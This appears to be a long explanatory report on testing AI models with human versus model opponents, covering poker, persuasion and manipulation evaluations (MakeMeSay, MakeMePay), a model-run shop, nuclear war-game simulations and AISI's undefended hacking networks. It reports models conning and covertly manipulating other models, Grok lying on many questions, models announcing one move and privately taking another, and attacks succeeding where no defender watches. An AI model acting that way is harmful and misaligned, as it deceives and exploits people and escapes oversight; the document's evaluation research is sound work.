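Testers could ask the language model for its move many times at each decision and estimate its probabilities from the answers. But GPT-5.4 costs $0.38 a hand, so asking ten times at each decision would cost $3.80 a hand, more than twice what Libratus's opponents were paid per hand.

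### What more money does not fix

#### Who plays, and for what

The International Federation of Poker recruited DeepStack's 33 opponents from 17 countries. Only the best three received prizes, of C$5,000, C$2,500 and C$1,250, so players well behind the leaders had no financial reason to continue. Of the 33 players, 22 stopped before 3,000 hands.

The players who finished lost 39.4 big blinds per 100 hands. The overall figure was 48.6, so those who stopped early must have lost about 74, roughly what a player loses by folding every hand. Weaker players may have given up sooner, or players with no chance left of a prize may have played carelessly. Either way, the overall margin probably overstates DeepStack's advantage over a motivated professional.

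Pluribus's opponents had better incentives. Each was guaranteed $0.40 a hand and could earn up to $1.60 by playing well.

A negotiating model could also look better or worse depending on where testers recruit its human opponents. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, in two games where players can cooperate or take advantage of each other. The Americans cooperated less with an AI than with a person, while the Japanese participants treated both alike.

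#### Time to learn

Facebook AI argues that thousands of hands over several days gave the professionals ample time to find Pluribus's weaknesses. The conditions favoured learning, because Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents and each player kept the same alias throughout, which let the others track that player's habits.

But we can't tell from the results whether the professionals improved. If each half of the match had 5,000 hands, the standard error would be about 3.5 big blinds per 100 hands for each half's win rate and about 5 for the difference between them. Pluribus's win rate would have had to fall by about 10 big blinds per 100 hands, twice its overall average, for the drop to be distinguishable from luck. Measuring a change between two halves takes four times as many hands as measuring the average with the same precision.

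#### How people play when they know it is an AI

People may change their strategy when they learn that their opponent is an AI, even before they see it play. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students, in groups of three, each choose a number from 0 to 100. The number closest to two thirds of the group's average won. If all the players reason this through to the end, they all choose zero.

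The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The share choosing zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%, and most who chose it said they expected the models to reason their way to zero. Both models had chosen 50. The mistake did not hurt the students' results, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50, but it might have in another game. Practice may explain part of the change, since the students always played the human version first. The difference in averages was no longer statistically significant when the session that began with the human version was excluded.

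In games that reward cooperation, people may be too trusting. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied 234 people playing repeated prisoner's dilemma games, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Most played against GPT-5.2 and the rest against another person. People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds without chat and in 84% when they could chat with it once before each game.

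When they could chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, although the gap had largely closed by the last few games. They also seemed to follow different rules:

| Estimated strategy, with chat before every round | Human partner | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the partner's last move | 40% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 15% | 40% |

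Anwar and Georgalos caution that these strategies are hard to tell apart when almost everyone cooperates. GPT-5.2 rarely betrayed anyone first, so the experiment could not show how long people would have tolerated betrayal. If they do cooperate regardless, a model that built up trust and then started cheating could win more from them than from people who thought they were playing a human.

Other experiments find the opposite reaction. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that in all five games it tested, people made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI. The effect of knowing that one is playing an AI therefore seems to depend on the game and on how the AI behaves, so testers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

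Evaluators can directly measure how telling people that their opponent is a machine affects their play. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 students in China played the prisoner's dilemma. Some knew whether each partner was a person or a machine, while others knew only that it could be either. Comparing the two groups separates people's reaction to the label from their reaction to how the partner plays. People who are searching for a model's weaknesses should know that they face a program and whether it will change, but they should not be told this when the aim is to estimate how the model would do against unsuspecting people.

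#### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human comparison, what qualifications and resources they had, and how they were recruited. It also asks developers to explain any differences between the human test and the AI test, or why there was no human comparison.

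Those items suit an exam that people and models take separately. When people are the opponents, readers also need to know how long each person played, whether past games were available, whether the system changed during the match, how pay depended on results, and how many dropped out.

### Combining models, attackers and people

Skilled people's time is best spent on questions that testers can't answer using cheaper opponents. Testers can first compare models with one another and with a near-equilibrium program, then train an attacker against the best model, and bring in people last.

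The first stage can rule out a model that makes outright mistakes. GPT-5.3, for example, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI, which made no attempt to exploit it. A model that passes may still have predictable habits, because GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents. Before the first shared cards, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, and an observant person would respond by folding almost everything.

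Testers should also give each model a good set-up before rejecting it. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) supplied models with advice written by experienced poker players and selected to fit each situation. With this advice, GPT-5.5's loss to GTO Wizard AI fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Keeping several models is also safer than keeping only the leader, because the ranking can change against human opponents, as it did on CodeClash's ladders.

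A trained attacker that beats a system shows that it has a serious weakness, while a failed attempt rules out only the kind of attack that was tried. Moravčík and colleagues tested DeepStack against human professionals and also against the local best response, a simple attacker that had exposed weaknesses in earlier poker programs. DeepStack beat the local best response by more than 35 big blinds per 100 hands.

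People can then test whether the attacks work by hand (the "gift" attack on KataGo did not) and look for other kinds of weakness. They should be skilled players who have studied the system's past games, including any that the attacker won. Each should play a long series against an unchanging copy of the system, for a payment that rises with every win.

Having eight people play 100 games each at Niemeijer's rate of $65 a game would cost $52,000 for one model and $520,000 for ten, which is why the earlier stages are worthwhile. If a model's win rate fell from 60% in the first half of each series to 50% in the second, 800 games would give about an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

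Eight people are too few to show that a weakness is hard to find. If all eight fail, up to 31% of similar players might still succeed in the same amount of time, at 95% confidence. With 30 people, the limit falls to about 10%. If anyone succeeds, the testers can teach the method to the others and see whether it works for them too.

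## Model stand-ins in tests for dangerous capabilities

AI companies test new models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as manipulating people or breaking into computer networks, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. Testing these abilities on unsuspecting people could hurt them, so in some tests another model plays the victim. Other tests have no opponent. Errors in these tests matter more than errors in a poker ranking. A company may release a model with too few safeguards if a test understates what it can do, and may restrict a harmless model or prepare for the wrong threat if a test overstates the danger.

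### MakeMeSay and MakeMePay

OpenAI has used two games in which one model tries to manipulate another. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the safety report published with that model, describes both.

In MakeMeSay, the manipulator receives a secret codeword, such as "crate", and tries to get a second model to say it. The manipulator may not say the word first. The second model stands in for a person and receives no information about the game until the end, when it gets the rules and guesses the codeword. The manipulator wins only if the second model has said the word and then fails to guess it.

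| Manipulator | Reported | Target | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | December 2024 | GPT-4o | 30% |
| o1 | December 2024 | GPT-4o | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | GPT-4o | 72% |
| Deep research, without web browsing | February 2025 | GPT-4o | 24% |
| Grok 4 | April 2026 | Grok 3 Mini | 13% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Grok 3 Mini | 8% |

The two oldest figures appear in *MakeMeSay*, a public version of the test for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) open-source testing software. The last two come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). xAI switched off the target's reasoning and ended each game after 15 turns. Grok 4.20's 8% can't be compared with GPT-4.5's 72% because the target and rules were different.

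xAI calls MakeMeSay a particularly simple test and concludes from Grok 4.20's poor score that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. That follows only if persuading people takes the same skill. Steering a conversation towards the word "crate" without arousing suspicion has little in common with arguing for a policy. A low score may also reflect less willingness to deceive. In a separate xAI test, Grok 4.20 lied on 27% of questions, compared with 43% for Grok 4.

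In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and another plays the "mark", who has received an imaginary $100 and should spend it rationally. OpenAI again used GPT-4o as the target and ran 1,000 conversations for each con artist. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of them, more than any other model, often by asking for only $2 or $3. If every payment had been $3, it would have collected 1.7% of the available money. Deep research, an OpenAI system for long research tasks, collected the largest share, 21%.

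The systems therefore rank differently on manipulation in the two games. Deep research did worse than GPT-4o at MakeMeSay but took more money than any other system at MakeMePay. The MakeMePay ranking also depends on whether one counts the number of payments or the total dollars.

A con artist model's score also depends on the instructions given to the mark. Inspect's *Make Me Pay* lets testers choose a "balanced" mark, which is told to be careful with money, a "guarded" one, which is told to expect deception and not to pay for any reason, or a "generous" one, which is told to give the money away as soon as possible. The same con artist could score near zero against the guarded mark and near 100% against the generous one. Testers would need evidence about how people behave to know which version resembles them.

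OpenAI rated GPT-4.5's persuasion risk as medium but was reconsidering its approach. It noted that real influence operations often rely on repeated exposure or emotional dependence, which a single conversation can't reproduce. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the company's main process for tracking severe risks. OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

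Other organisations kept using the tests for longer. xAI reported a MakeMeSay score in April 2026, but its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, has no section on manipulation. TakeOverBench chose MakeMeSay for *Persuasion & manipulation*, a web page that tracks dangerous abilities, mainly because OpenAI had adopted it. The page's latest entry, 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, had gone 13 months without an update. On the page, TakeOverBench asks researchers to test new models regularly on people instead.

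### Persuasion studies with people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three studies, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

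The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, were told to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. All except the ordinary workers could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Opinion shift they caused, in points | Extra shift caused by AI |
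|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave the debaters the kind of access an adaptive opponent would want. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions, see which of their conversations had worked, and find out what the AI would have said at any point. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

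The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human message length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more, and the total number of claims predicted this change better than the number of accurate claims did.

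In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. People who had talked to the AI in the fourth study were no more generous with a new bonus than the other participants.

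The results make xAI's conclusion about Grok 4.20 look doubtful. The model looked like a poor manipulator on MakeMeSay, yet it belonged to a group of models that outperformed expert human persuaders on average. The averages don't show how Grok 4.20 did by itself, and open argument is different from covert manipulation. But a company could have learned little from the 8% about whether its model could change people's political opinions.

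The study doesn't show how models would do against people who are trying to resist. The participants had no reason to suspect a trick, no stake in keeping their original opinion and no AI assistant to check the claims, so they were much less guarded than the mark in MakeMePay. They were also poor at spotting false claims. Whether they thought a partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

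Researchers could check whether a model can stand in for people here by having the same ten models try the same task on both human and model targets. If the ten ranked in much the same order on both, the cheaper test with model targets would be useful for ranking new models, even if its percentages were wrong for people.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Researchers have tested models' ability to run a shop with both simulated and real customers. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model runs a simulated vending machine for months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is simple, and the test measures whether the model can keep doing them sensibly. The customers follow a demand formula, so they buy less when prices rise but don't haggle.

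Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, turning $500 into an average of about $2,200 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But its results varied widely, and in its worst run it finished with $476.

Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month in 2025. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and messaged customers, most of whom worked for Anthropic. The shop's value fell from $1,000 to under $800. The Decoder reports that Claudius sold goods below cost and gave discounts. According to Anthropic, mischievous employees goaded it into selling items at a substantial loss, especially tungsten cubes.

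The simulation could not have revealed this weakness, because its customers could not ask for a discount. The employees had nothing to lose by asking, and anyone who got a discount could tell a colleague.

Other differences may also have contributed to the gap:

- The two results come from different Claude models.
- One is an average over several runs and the other is a single run. In the simulation, too, the best model sometimes lost money.
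- The real shop had more varied stock, including special orders with no obvious market price.
- Anthropic's employees knew that an AI ran the shop and enjoyed testing it. Ordinary customers might have asked for fewer favours, while professional fraudsters might have taken more.

A second phase of the trial used newer models, more tools and an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which set business goals and approved strategies. The shop began to make money. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, although the manager's overall record was mixed. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that the changes were made together, so it's unclear which of them helped. The customers may also have behaved differently, since by the sixth month they may have tired of jokes they enjoyed in the first.

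The manager is a different kind of model stand-in, because it takes the place of a human supervisor. If it shares the shopkeeper's tendency to please, it may approve discounts it should stop.

*AutoVend* (2026) describes a larger version of the simulation, Vending-Bench 2, which covers a simulated year, and its Arena, where several models compete, each running one vending machine. Competition adds strategy to the test because each model's best price depends on what the others charge. But the competitors are all models, and a rival that undercuts prices puts a different kind of pressure on a shopkeeper than a customer who appeals for sympathy.

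### War games

Governments use war games to explore how a crisis might develop. Some researchers now have models play the leaders, because real leaders can't play hundreds of rounds and researchers can't stage a real nuclear crisis as a test. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games of a simulated nuclear crisis. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once.

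Both sides choose simultaneously each turn. Each first assesses the situation and predicts the other's move, then announces an intention and privately picks an action, which may differ from the announcement. The options run from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software simulates an accident by replacing a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knows it was an accident.

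Claude won 67% of its games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 50% and Gemini 33%. But the results depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline:

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% |

Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. If the two models were evenly matched with and without a deadline, a reversal this complete would happen by chance about one time in 32. The pattern is probably real, but six games are too few to estimate the size of the effect. A test that used only games without a deadline would have made GPT-5.2 look passive.

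In the simulations, no model ever chose to give way or withdraw, even when it was losing. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against how people reason. In an uncalibrated simulation, a model that escalates may be responding sensibly to an opponent that never backs down, and it might behave differently against a human leader who offered a way out.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared human experts with players simulated by earlier models in the same two-move war game about a conflict between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, the differences depended on the model and on how the researchers used it. The models' choices were more or less aggressive depending on whether they first simulated a discussion among the players or stated a team's actions directly.

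The simulated players had little real exchange in their discussions, and giving them different backgrounds and preferences didn't reproduce the differences found among people. A simulated team could therefore match the average human choice on some questions and still be a poor opponent, because a real crisis involves one particular leader rather than the average of many. The models in this study are more than two years old, so the size of the gap may have changed. The dependence on set-up is a more lasting concern, since Payne found that deadlines had a similar effect on newer models.

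### Tests with no opponent

Many tests of dangerous abilities measure how well a system completes a task when nobody is trying to stop it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) also rates METR's longer tasks on 16 features that make real work "messy". One is whether the environment exploits mistakes, as a competitor would. Others include limited resources, unfamiliar situations and the need to coordinate in real time.

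The tasks had an average of 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight. Writing a good research paper would have nine to 15. None of the tasks required models to cooperate or compete with people or other agents. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points below what the task's length alone would predict. The study adds the features together, so it can't show how much of this drop comes from exploited mistakes. Models improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy tasks, but even the messier tasks had so few of the features that they provide little evidence about contests.

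AISI tests hacking ability on two simulated company networks, in each of which a model must complete a long series of steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the two networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI reported in May that a newer version had completed that network in six of ten attempts and the other in three.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that these networks lack active defenders and some common security tools, and that a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In July, AISI noted that the networks still lacked these defences.

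Reporting the result this way is careful because it limits the conclusion to the conditions of the test. The missing defenders could make a large difference. A model that tries many things until one works may do very well when nobody is watching, but a defender might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest. When real defenders are absent or overworked, though, an undefended network is a realistic test.

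AISI plans to add monitoring and defenders who respond during an attack, partly because undefended networks are becoming too easy to tell the best models apart. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends including active defenders. If those defenders are models, the same questions about stand-ins will apply to them. A team of human defenders might connect two odd events a week apart, while a model might respond faster but always in the same way.

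One recent test did use a defended network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a September 2026 comparison of AI models by Booz Allen, an American consulting firm. Each model worked without supporting software, and only Claude Mythos reached the final goal. According to the headline, adding an inexpensive program around the models erased the ranking. The original test may therefore have greatly understated what some models can do when someone prepares them well.

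### Which way the errors run

A test overstates a model's ability when the stand-in is easier to beat than the people it represents. The stand-in may be weak, or it may have flaws that people lack, such as obeying a fake administrator in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy experiment. A test also overstates ability when nobody looks for the tested model's weaknesses, as in Vending-Bench.

When the attacker and the target come from the same model family, the attacker's score can be misleadingly high or low. The attacker may be better at producing arguments that persuade the target, but the target may also be better at detecting the attacker's usual approach.

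A test understates ability when the stand-in is harder to beat than real people. A model reads every word, never gets tired and can follow an instruction to refuse all requests for money, whereas people answer messages while doing something else. Poor prompting has the same effect, which is why OpenAI describes its scores as probable lower limits. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks preparing each of two models for its tasks, and gave the others the same software with few changes. Limits on computation can also lower scores. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving on AISI's networks when it reached the maximum allowed.

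These errors can occur together in one test, and their sizes are usually unknown. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much they matter. Suppose a model playing a con artist gets money from a model target in 90% of conversations. The developer wants to know how often it would succeed against people who expect a fraud attempt and can ask an AI assistant about each message. A rough estimate is

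success = 0.9 × c × (1 − d) + 0.1 × m,

where c is the share of the winning methods that would also work on an unsuspecting person, and d is the share of those that an alert person with AI help would stop. The last term allows for poor prompting: m is the share of the failed conversations that a better-prepared model would have won. Setting d to zero gives the estimate for unsuspecting people.

| Invented case | c | d | m | Unsuspecting people | Alert people with AI help |
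|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most wins relied on quirks of the model target | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 18% | 9% |
| Most methods also work on people, but AI help stops half | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 73% | 37% |
| The model target was already on guard, and the con artist was poorly prompted | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 95% | 86% |

The test result is 90% in all three cases, yet the estimate for alert people ranges from 9% to 86%. Experiments with people could narrow this range, but more conversations with the same target would not. Testers could recruit people who agree to take part in a study of fraud, warn half of them, give some of the warned group an AI assistant, and then try the winning methods on everyone. This needs far fewer people than a full ranking of models, especially with the staged approach described for games.

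How much an error matters depends on the kind of harm. If a fraudster can message 1,000 people at almost no cost, even a 9% success rate produces about 90 victims, so a developer might want safeguards in all three cases. If a plan requires deceiving five people in turn, and their reactions are independent, it has a 47% chance of success if each deception has an 86% chance of working, but only a 0.7% chance if each has a 37% chance. Here, mistaking the third case for the second would make a serious danger look negligible.
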